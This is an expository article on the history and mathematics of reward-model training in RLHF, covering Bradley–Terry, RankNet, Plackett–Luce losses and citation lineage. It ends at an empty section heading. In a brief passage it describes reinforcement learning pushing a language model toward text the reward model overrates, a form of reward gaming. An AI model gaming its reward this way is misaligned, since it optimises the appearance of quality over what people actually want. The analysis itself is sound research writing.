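# Rediscovered techniques in language-model reward modeling and their uncited ancestors

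## How reward models are trained, and how to tell a rediscovery

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train the reward model on human judgments, then use its scores to adjust the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

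Much of the mathematics behind RLHF is older than language models. Statisticians were turning the results of paired comparisons into scores by the early 1950s. Web-search engineers later trained functions to rank documents, machine-translation researchers tuned their systems by ranking candidate translations, and control theorists studied how to steer a system while penalizing departures from its default behavior. Only some of RLHF's developers cited this work. How much of RLHF is rediscovery depends on how the procedure works and on what counts as the same method.

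### Why people compare instead of scoring

After its main training, a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text like its training data. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answers in two sentences and stops.

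People can often pick the better of two answers even when it is hard to write a formula for what makes it better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) relied on such judgments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, before anyone applied the method to chatbots. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which clip was better, which took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers fitted a network to the choices and used its output as the reward in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded actions more frequent. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, even though it is unclear how one would write a reward function for a backflip by hand.

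Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains and equally useful for learning what they wanted, even though a mark out of ten also shows how much better one clip is than another. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they too found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. They settled on showing each labeler (a person hired to judge responses) four continuations of a text and asking for the best one.

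In its simplest form, a human comparison records a prompt, two responses, and which response the person preferred, but not why or by how much.

### One prompt through the three steps

The recipe that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). This is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the immediate predecessor of ChatGPT.

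The first step is supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and the researchers used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to produce similar answers. For the cannonball question, a contractor might have written that the pumpkin would burst. The fine-tuned model answers questions instead of rambling. It also serves later as the reference model, and further training must not move the model's behavior too far from it.

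The second step builds the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues print two real responses to the cannonball prompt. GPT-3 without the extra training wrote that the cannonball would bounce off, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The finished InstructGPT wrote that nobody could predict the result accurately, listed the factors involved, and allowed that the pumpkin might break, fall over or be obliterated. Suppose a labeler has to choose between them and takes the long-winded answer over the false one. (The pair is only an illustration. In the actual project most of the candidates came from the supervised models.)

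The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with the last layer, which predicts words, replaced by one that outputs a single number. It scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry model applies the logistic function to the difference between the scores to predict the chance that the labeler picks the winner. Hypothetical scores of 1.0 for the cautious answer and 0.5 for the magnet answer would give a 62 percent chance. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise this chance for every pair in the data. Because only the difference matters, adding a hundred to every score would not change the predictions, so the researchers shifted the scores afterwards to make the contractors' own demonstrations average zero.

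The pairs came from rankings. Each labeler ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, or memorized the examples, after a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training.

A reward model's scores are a noisy summary of labelers' judgments, which are themselves noisy. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models were 72.4 percent accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 percent accurate for a held-out group.

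The third step is reinforcement learning. A copy of the supervised model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. No person reads these responses, and the 31,000 prompts in this stage carried no human labels. The KL penalty keeps the model near the reference model by deducting more from the reward as the model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same arrangement to train a summarizer of Reddit posts. It gives a practical reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model's scores become unreliable outside the range of text it was fitted to.

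The pumpkin answer also shows how a model can pick up a preference nobody asked for. Ouyang and colleagues presented it as a mistake, since the pumpkin would very likely explode and the model should have said so. They suspected that their own instructions were partly responsible. They had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, so labelers may have favored answers that hedge. The reward model would then have learned to score such answers higher, and the language model was trained to raise its score. This conjecture is untested in the paper, but it accurately describes how a preference would get from labeling instructions into a finished model.

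Labelers nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model each time. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one part of a longer sequence that includes reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers and no reward model is necessary. Some developers drop the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

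### Learning to rank

The scoring problem arose earlier in search engines. Given a user's query, a scoring function takes the query and one candidate document and returns a number for relevance, and the engine sorts the candidates by that number. Learning to rank is the field that fits this function to examples instead of writing it by hand. The examples may be explicit judgments of which documents suit a query, or the clicks of ordinary users. During training, an algorithm compares the order the scores produce with the order in the examples and adjusts the function where they disagree. It compares documents only with other documents for the same query.

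The second step of RLHF fits this description, with the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents, and the reward model as the scoring function. Each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt, so the magnet answer is compared with other answers about cannonballs and never with an answer about tax law. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) make the substitution explicit in *LiPO*, but use the language model itself as the scoring function. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also treats preference training as a ranking task. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists RankNet (2005) and ListNet (2007) among ranking methods, most of which also apply to human preferences.

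The match covers how the scoring function is fitted but not how it is used. A search engine sorts documents that already exist, so a page that the function wrongly scores high does limited damage. In RLHF, the language model is trained to produce new text that raises the score, so training can push it toward text that the function overrates.

### When two methods count as the same

Two methods share a formula when renaming the parts of one gives the other. Liu and colleagues prove several results of this kind, including one about direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. They show that DPO minimizes the pairwise loss that Burges and colleagues published for search ranking in 2005, applied to a particular choice of score.

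Other methods share only a purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning, like reward modeling, recovers a reward function from human evidence, but it learns from demonstrations of the task and uses different calculations. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, call the two problems highly related and note that the RLHF literature contains little discussion of the older one. Readers may miss a useful comparison as a result, but this is not a rediscovery, because nobody derived the same equation twice.

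A rediscovery is hard to identify when two methods look alike but rest on different assumptions. Christiano and colleagues say that their way of asking people for preferences closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. But the earlier group assumed that the reward measures distance from some unknown ideal behavior, and tested the idea on artificial feedback generated from that assumption. A difference in assumptions matters if it changes what the trained model ends up preferring, and even a small difference can do this. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model but added a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. This caps the predicted chance that a person prefers either option at 95 percent, and a single careless click shifts the scores less.

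### Named, one-remove and unnamed ancestors

Whether a later paper credits an earlier work is a separate question from how similar the two are, and reference lists largely settle it. The earlier work is a *named* ancestor if the later paper cites it, a *one-remove* ancestor if the later paper doesn't cite it but cites another work that does, and an *unnamed* ancestor if neither is true.

Each label applies to a later paper and one ancestor, so the same ancestor can have different labels for different papers. Christiano and colleagues (2017) name Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper as the source of their loss, along with a choice rule from mathematical psychology and the Elo ratings used in chess. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) use the same loss and cite the 2017 paper, but they don't cite Bradley and Terry, RankNet or any survey of learning to rank. Bradley and Terry's label is therefore "named"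 for the 2017 paper and "at one remove" for the 2022 paper.

Members of the InstructGPT team had reason to know where the method came from. Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano had all co-written the 2020 summarization paper with Stiennon and colleagues, which stated that its reward modeling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank". The missing citation is probably due to habit, since authors cite the nearest working version of a technique and leave out that version's own sources. A missing citation also doesn't show that someone invented a technique independently, because researchers pick up methods from textbooks, colleagues and software libraries that they may not cite.

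A shared formula does not prove that one method descends from another, either. The logistic function is the standard way to turn a number into a probability, so two groups that have never heard of each other could easily both apply it to a difference of scores. According to Liu and colleagues, DPO's inventors based their losses on the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models, which come from statistics. The equivalence with the search-engine loss is a theorem, but it does not show whether DPO borrowed anything from search engineering. Showing descent requires separate evidence, such as a citation, a shared author, or a plain statement like the one by Ouyang and colleagues that their method follows the work of 2019 and 2020.

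By these standards, the idea that RLHF rests on uncited ancestors is only partly true. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, and describe their own contribution as scaling it up to deep networks and harder tasks. Ziegler and colleagues credit their KL penalty to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. A September 2020 paper acknowledged the debt to learning to rank in a sentence, but in February 2024 Liu and colleagues wrote that their formulation explicitly connected to that field "for the first time". Their claim is broader than the 2020 sentence because it concerns training the language model itself on whole ranked lists, and they support it with proofs and experiments. They do cite the 2020 paper, as the source of a dataset.

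## The pairwise logistic loss, from chess tournaments to reward models

Reward-model training turns human choices into scores with one short formula. Let response A have the score a and response B the score b. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A over B) = σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 0.5. Training also needs a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The standard choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever the person actually chose. If the person picked A, the loss is

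−log σ(a − b) = log(1 + e^(b − a))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is 0.731. If the labeler does pick A, the loss is 0.313. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with a score, has a size of 0.269 for each score, which is one minus the predicted probability. Its sign is opposite for the two scores, so a training step pushes A's score up and B's down with equal strength. In a reward model, a network produces the scores, and the gradient passes back to its weights. If the labeler had picked B, the loss would have been 1.313 and the gradient's size 0.731. The gradient is small when the prediction was already right, and its size is at most 1 even when the prediction was very wrong.

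Summed over all comparisons, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to an item's score is its actual wins minus its expected wins. The loss is minimized when the two are equal for every item. A chess player who won 12 of 20 games therefore gets the score that gives 12 expected wins against those same opponents.

### From chess to web search

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this method for chess tournaments in 1929. He gave each player a positive strength and set the chance that one player beats another at the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each player's score is the logarithm of their strength, this is the same formula. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 correspond to strengths of 4.48 and 1.65, so the first player's chance of winning is 4.48 divided by 6.13, which is again 0.731.

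Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in the statistics journal *Biometrika* in 1952, and statisticians named it after them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes its original purpose as ranking sports teams. That description fits Zermelo's work better, because the title of the 1952 paper refers to "incomplete block designs", which are experiments where each judge sees only some of the items under test.

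In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce also derived the formula, starting from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If diners choose soup over salad two to one, adding a sandwich to the menu may draw people away from both, but the ratio of soup to salad must stay two to one. With two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model, and with more it leads to the losses on whole rankings.

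Sun and colleagues set out what a developer has to assume to get the logistic curve. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a probability of 0.731 means that 73.1% of annotators would pick A. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the model is the one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic version prevailed because it fitted data better and made the mathematics easier.

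A score of this kind describes a population of annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling comparisons from people who disagree produces a single score that depends partly on which people the developer sampled and how, not a neutral "human preference".

The formula reached web search in the early 2000s. According to *RankNet*, a Microsoft Research retrospective on the algorithm, researchers and the company's search team began working together in 2004 to make search results more relevant. RankNet was the first of three generations of ranking algorithms they shipped. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) described how it worked. A small neural network computed one score for each document from 569 features, many of them counts, drawn from sources such as its title, web address and text. Human raters had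 graded some of the documents from 1 to 5 for a given query, and any two with different grades formed a training pair.

Burges and colleagues trained on 384,314 documents, which made 3,464,289 pairs. They tested the rankings on 2,834 other queries with a measure that covers the top 15 results and equals 1 for a perfect ordering. Their best network scored 0.488, and the best of the older methods, RankProp, scored 0.460. Both scores are low, probably in part because raters had graded only about one percent of the test documents, so a good page without a grade lowered the ranker's score.

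### The same function in 2005 and 2020

RankNet's loss looks different on the page. Write d for the difference between the two scores and t for the target probability that the first document should rank higher. Burges and colleagues give the loss as

−t·d + log(1 + e^d)

When the first document has the higher grade, t is 1 and the expression is −d + log(1 + e^d). Since −d is log(e^(−d)), this simplifies to log(1 + e^(−d)), or −log σ(d). With d = 1, it equals −1 + 1.313 = 0.313, as before.

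Burges and colleagues set the target t to 1 or 0 in every experiment except one on ties, so the loss they used to train RankNet on search data is exactly the one Stiennon and colleagues wrote down for their summarizer in 2020. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic paper, uses the same loss, written as log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). The losses also match for targets between 0 and 1. When a contractor called two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between them, which is RankNet's loss with t = 0.5.

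RankNet learned to weigh 569 numerical features that engineers had chosen in advance as possibly relevant, whereas a reward model takes the text of the prompt and response as input.

The networks grew along with the inputs. A two-layer RankNet with ten hidden units has 5,711 adjustable weights (569 inputs times ten, plus 21 others), while the largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had 6.7 billion. Anthropic's next paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), describes reward models with up to 52 billion.

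Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons and Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000, far fewer than RankNet's three and a half million pairs. But RankNet's raters graded documents one at a time, and the researchers made the pairs afterwards, so one graded document could appear in many of them. In the two RLHF datasets, each pair required a new judgment.

### Who cites Bradley and Terry

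Anyone who wants to follow the formula back through reference lists will get to different places depending on where they start.

| Paper | Bradley and Terry | Luce | Work on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burges and colleagues, 2005 | Cited, as too restrictive | Not cited | Several earlier ranking algorithms |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Cited as the model in use | Cited, along with Shepard and Elo | No search ranking |
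| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Not cited | Not cited | A textbook by Liu and papers by Bartell, Fuhr and Joachims, but not RankNet |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Not cited | Not cited | None |

Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2017 and 2020 papers, but neither cites both lines of descent. The newer citation is reasonable, because search engineers had trained networks to score items from pairwise comparisons, while the older statistical work had mostly dealt with fixed lists of competitors.

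Askell and colleagues credit the loss only to the 2017 paper. They also compare whole language models, report the results as Elo scores and mention chess, but they cite neither Elo nor any statistician. Bai and colleagues say their training setup is identical to the one Askell and colleagues used in 2021. A reader who starts with Bai and colleagues' paper has to go through two more to find the names Bradley and Terry. The InstructGPT paper, published the same year as Bai and colleagues' paper, doesn't mention them either.

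*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which presented DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, still calls its preference models "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models" and cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. It adds that the models have the same form as those Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019. Another laboratory trained reward models on the same equation in 2022 without naming it.

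RankNet and RLHF are less directly related than their matching formulas suggest. Burges and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry. Christiano and colleagues also cite Bradley and Terry but not RankNet, so the two methods descend separately from the same source. By 2020 RankNet is an indirect ancestor of RLHF through Liu's textbook, which covers it.

### What the statisticians knew

By the late 1950s, statisticians knew a good deal about when such scores are meaningful. The simplest fact is that only differences between scores matter, so the zero point has to be chosen, which is why InstructGPT shifted its scores. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero because the learning problem leaves the position of the rewards "underdetermined". Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. Sparrow's raters could mark every response as bad,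 and in that case the loss behaved as if an extra option with a score of 0 had been included in the comparison, which fixes the zero point of the scale.

In RLHF, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore can't be used to determine whether a good answer about cannonballs deserves a higher score than a good answer about tax law. This is mostly harmless in reinforcement learning, since the language model chooses among responses to the prompt it is given and the constant is the same for all of them. But it matters to anyone who reads the scores as an absolute measure of quality.

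A difference of 1 between two reward scores always means a 73.1 percent predicted probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. Bai and colleagues convert this difference to about 174 Elo points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10.

Comparisons don't always determine the scores. Imagine two chess clubs whose members have never played each other. Every member of one club could gain a hundred points without changing the prediction for any game already played, so the results can't show which club is stronger. Now suppose the clubs meet once and the first club wins every game. The results now favor the first club, but they put no upper limit on its lead. If one player beats another three times out of three, a gap of 1 between their scores gives those three wins a probability of 39 percent, a gap of 2 gives 68 percent, and a gap of 5 gives 98 percent. A larger gap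 always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. A single loss makes it finite. For a player who wins three games out of four, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of three, about 1.10.

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. stated the condition that rules out both problems. A finite set of best scores exists, and is unique apart from the added constant, if for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains at least one item that has beaten an item in the other.

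Not every pair of items has to be compared directly, because the model can infer a missing comparison from a chain of others. Burges and colleagues prove that if the items are arranged in any order and the probability for each neighboring pair is fixed, the probability for every other pair follows. For example, if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case. They multiply to 2.25, so A should beat C 69 percent of the time.

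The case of the undefeated player also explains an odd remark in the RankNet paper. Burges and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry only to say that the model's assumption is "overly restrictive" for their needs. Their example is a ranking in which A is certain to beat B, B to beat C, and A to beat C. No set of finite strengths can reproduce this ranking, but neither can finite RankNet scores, because a logistic function never quite reaches 1. RankNet's probabilities are Bradley–Terry probabilities. The difference is that RankNet can be trained on target probabilities that the model cannot produce. Its scores move toward those targets until training stops, and Burges and colleagues kept the version of the network that did best on separate validation queries.

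### One comparison per response

Preference data for language models are far from meeting Ford's condition. In a typical dataset, a labeler compares two responses once, such as the cautious answer about the cannonball and the magnet answer, and neither is compared with any other response. One response in each pair therefore never loses. If every response had its own free score, the best fit would push each winner's score infinitely far above its loser's, and there would be no way to score a response that nobody had compared. Rankings like the ones behind InstructGPT link more responses to each other, but they don't link responses to different prompts, and the top response in each ranking still never loses.

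Sun and colleagues quantify the shortage. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N, and the best known methods need somewhat more. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. Each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average, which is easily enough for the classical theory to apply. Reward-model data usually contain N/2 comparisons for N responses. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 1.15 million. The formula omits constant factors, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful.

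The 2021 Anthropic paper uses the formula in two ways. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between a handful of language models and fitted one number to each model, as Zermelo did for chess players. They then used the same loss to train networks that score text no one has rated.

The second use works because the responses share features. In 1973 Springall, whose work Sun and colleagues cite, replaced the free score of each item with a weighted sum of its measured features. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer is factually correct, and correct answers beat incorrect ones in 75 pairs out of 100. All 100 pairs are used to estimate a single weight, which comes out at 1.10, even if no two pairs share a prompt or a response. A new answer can then be scored as soon as somebody checks whether it is correct. The calculation is ordinary logistic regression on the difference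 between the two items' features. A reward model does the same with features that the network learns.

The infinity problem can still occur when scores depend on features. The scores stay finite as long as no choice of weights puts every winner above its loser. With one feature and 25 upsets, that condition is easily met. But a network with billions of weights can often fit every training pair, upsets included, so memorization causes the same problem as an undefeated player. The InstructGPT reward model, which overfitted after one pass over shuffled pairs, is an example. Reward-model developers address this by limiting training. Bai and colleagues typically make a single pass through the data. Christiano and colleagues penalized large weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

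Much of what the network learns comes from data other than the comparisons. Ordinary text has already taught it which responses resemble each other, and Askell and colleagues also trained the reward model on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before the real comparisons. On average, this extra stage helped when only 500 or 5,000 real pairs were available. They were surprised that pairs separating only good from bad helped more than pairs taken from a finer ranking.

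They suspected that the finer ranking taught the model an order it later had to unlearn, and tested this on a toy problem. They gave 676 two-letter symbols a random true ranking, trained models on scrambled versions of it, and then retrained them on the true one. Models that started with a more scrambled ranking learned the true one more slowly. When the scrambling was heavy enough, they did worse than a model trained only on the true ranking. A shared network fills gaps in sparse data with what it learned before, which can be wrong for the task.

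Sun and colleagues also prove that a standard type of network can recover the true rewards from such comparisons, up to the usual constant. The proof treats the text as a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. It assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with those numbers and that training gets close to the best possible fit. Under these conditions, the prediction error shrinks toward zero as the number of comparisons grows.

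The theorem offers less practical reassurance than it seems to, because its convergence rate worsens as the embedding gets longer. Ignoring slower-moving factors, the error falls as the number of comparisons raised to the power −(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d), where d is the length of the embedding, β measures smoothness and α is a further regularity constant. With α = 0, β = 2 and ten dimensions, the exponent is −1/6, so 64 times as many comparisons halve the error. With 4,000 dimensions, a plausible length for a large language model, the exponent is about −0.0005 and more data barely helps. Reward models plainly learn from far fewer comparisons than that would require, probably because preferences depend on much less than the full embedding, a condition the theorem doesn't assume.

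A second result in the same paper is more useful for collecting data. The bound on the error in the reward difference has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p is close to the true probability that one response beats the other. This product is 0.25 for evenly matched responses but 0.0099 for a pair where 99 percent of people agree, which makes the bound far looser. Close comparisons therefore give more information about the size of a difference than lopsided ones, and Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. They also argue against the custom of comparing only responses to the same prompt, since nothing in their mathematics requires it. Comparisons across prompts would supply some of the information about prompt-level bonuses that ordinary data lack, although labelers might find it strange to compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and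 a tax calculation.

### Whether the logistic form is necessary

Sun and colleagues also argue that reward modeling doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. In their view, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so it can learn any order-preserving transformation of the true reward. They propose an alternative objective that ordinary binary classifiers can optimize, and compare it with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 runs across six base language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise. They report that the results support the classifiers.

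If a system samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. But reinforcement learning averages the scores, so their sizes matter too. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2. A language model that always gives the middle response averages 1, and so does a model that gives the worst and the best half the time each. If the top score is 10 instead, the order is the same, but the second model averages 5, so training now favors it over the first.

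Bai and colleagues openly rely on the size of score gaps. They tested whether the gap between two responses predicted the share of crowdworkers who preferred the higher-scoring one. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the results matched the logistic curve very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. They argue that good calibration lets developers trust that a rise in reward will mean a predictable rise in how often people prefer the model's responses, at least within the range of scores tested. The relation no longer held when reinforcement learning pushed toward much higher scores.

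This kind of calibration only measures how accurately a model predicts the labelers' choices. In the worst failure that Bai and colleagues report, somebody asks how US presidential elections work. One answer is an admission of ignorance, and the other is a fluent explanation with errors, including a claim that a candidate needs 250 electoral votes (the number is 270). The preference models gave the fluent answer a much higher score. Anthropic's staff had written both answers by hand, so the example was unlike the training data, but a hurried human reader could make the same mistake.

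### Ratings or comparisons

Researchers who train ranking functions have long disagreed about whether to predict a grade for each item (the pointwise approach) or the winner of each pair (the pairwise approach). RankProp, RankNet's strongest competitor, was pointwise because it fitted target values for individual documents. RankNet performed better, which is some evidence for the pairwise approach, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

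Christiano and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2017. They replaced human judges with the true score from the simulated task, then trained one reward model on comparisons and another directly on the scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. They thought this was probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, they clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign, and neither method was consistently better. These results concern numerical scales and don't show whether people are better at giving comparisons or scores.

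*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) applied two losses to the same human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. One penalized the squared difference between the predicted and human ratings. The other was computed on pairs of summaries and penalized disagreement with the human ratings about which was better. This second loss is RankNet's, applied to summaries instead of web pages.

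A fair comparison of ratings and pairwise preferences on modern chatbot data required both kinds of judgment on the same responses. NVIDIA researchers collected these in 2024 in a dataset called HelpSteer2-Preference. They already had ratings for pairs of responses, and they asked annotators to say which response in each pair was better and why. When they trained matched reward models on the two sets of labels, the best versions of the two approaches performed similarly. The strongest reward model was trained on ratings first and then on preferences. This is probably the right answer to a question that web-search researchers had argued over two decades earlier. Ratings and comparisons carry overlapping information, and a developer who can afford both has some reason to collect both.

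The pairwise loss remains the textbook choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) bases its account of the "canonical" RLHF framework on the Bradley–Terry model, cites the 1952 paper, and treats the loss as an ordinary choice model of the kind economists fit to consumer decisions. A survey is better evidence of what the field teaches than of what companies use, since a laboratory can train its reward models with a different loss without publishing it.

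## Losses on whole rankings: Plackett–Luce and listwise learning

A labeler who ranks nine responses gives more information than one who compares two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. Each response has a strength, e raised to the power of its score. The chance of picking it is its strength divided by the total strength of all responses still on the list.

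For three responses with scores a, b and c, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

P(A, B, C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c)

If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. The probability that A comes first is 7.389 divided by 11.107, or 0.665. The probability that B then comes ahead of C is 0.731. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.721. Ranking only two responses takes a single choice, so the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

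A developer could also multiply the three Bradley–Terry probabilities, 0.731 for A over B, 0.881 for A over C and 0.731 for B over C. The product is 0.471 and the loss is 0.753. This differs from the Plackett–Luce result because the pairwise calculation treats the comparisons as separate events, whose outcomes can form a preference cycle. With these scores, the two possible cycles have a total probability of 0.127, so the probabilities of the six possible rankings add up to 0.873, whereas under Plackett–Luce they add up to 1.

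The two losses also push the scores differently. In the pairwise loss, the comparison with A pushes B's score down by 0.269 and the comparison with C pushes it up by the same amount, so B's score doesn't change. In the Plackett–Luce loss, the first choice pushes B's score down by only 0.245, which is B's chance of coming first, and the second choice pushes it up by 0.269, so B's score rises slightly.

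### Earlier uses of the formula

Luce's choice rule of 1959 gives the probability of each pick in a ranking. Robin Plackett worked out the probability of a whole ranking in "The analysis of permutations" (1975), and the model is now named after both men.

David Cox had published the Plackett–Luce formula in 1972 while studying survival times, with order of death in place of order of preference. At each death, Cox's method calculates the chance that this particular patient, out of everyone still alive, would be the next to die, using a strength that depends on factors such as the patient's age and treatment. Multiplying these chances gives what Cox called the partial likelihood. The underlying death rate, which all patients share, cancels out of each calculation, so a researcher can estimate the effect of a treatment without knowing how the death rate changes over time.

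Economists call the Plackett–Luce model the exploded logit because it splits one ranking into several ordinary choices. Beggs, Cardell and Hausman used it in 1981 to analyze rankings from a survey on the demand for electric cars.

Soon after RankNet, search researchers moved from training on pairs to training on whole lists. ListNet (Cao and colleagues, 2007) turns the human grades for a list of documents into probabilities that add up to 1, does the same with the model's scores, and penalizes the difference between the two. ListMLE (Xia and colleagues, 2008) uses the negative log of the Plackett–Luce probability as its loss, with a trained function supplying the scores.

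### The best of four

OpenAI's first reward model for text, in 2019, used a loss on lists. Ziegler and colleagues fitted it to their labelers' choices among four continuations with

loss = −log( e^(score of the chosen one) / sum of e^score over all four )

(The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign.) This is the first factor of the Plackett–Luce probability for a list of four. If all four scores are equal, the choice has probability 0.25 and the loss is 1.386.

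Labelers chose among four options because they had to read the prompt only once, and more options spread that effort. A choice among four can carry up to 2 bits of information, twice as much as a comparison of two, and a full ranking of four can carry up to 4.6. The labels were too noisy to reach those limits. Two labelers picked the same continuation 38 percent of the time when asked for the most positive text and 46 percent of the time when asked for the best summary of a Reddit post, against 25 percent for random guessing. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time.

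Their reference list doesn't contain Luce, Plackett or any work on ranking, but it does include Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, which cites Luce, so he is an indirect ancestor. Later papers trace the same expression to different sources. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, derives it from the Plackett–Luce model by keeping only the top choice, and credits both Luce and Plackett. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, call it a contrastive loss and cite a 2018 paper by van den Oord and colleagues on learning representations. The expression is also ListNet's loss, in the form Liu and colleagues give, when one response is labeled 1 and the others 0.

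### Turning rankings into pairs

If rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, breaking them into every possible pair, as InstructGPT's developers did, gives scores that converge to the true ones as the number of rankings grows. This works because the chance that A appears anywhere above B in a ranking is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for the two, however many other responses are on the list.

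Statisticians call this procedure rank breaking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues studied it in 2013 as a faster way to fit the Plackett–Luce model. They found that using all the pairs in a ranking is consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, but using only neighboring pairs is not.

For the three responses A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, A and C are neighbors only when B comes first or last. A is above C in 81 percent of those rankings, but in 88 percent of all rankings. Estimating the gap between their scores from only the rankings where they are neighbors would therefore give 1.42 instead of 2.

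Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that training on all the pairs in a ranking needs more data than training on the probability of the whole ranking to reach the same accuracy. They describe the pairwise approach as a composite likelihood, meaning that it multiplies the probabilities of overlapping pieces of data as if they were independent. A ranking of nine responses consists of only eight choices, since the last place is automatic, so treating its 36 pairs as separate facts overstates how much the labeler revealed.

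### Errors at the top of the list

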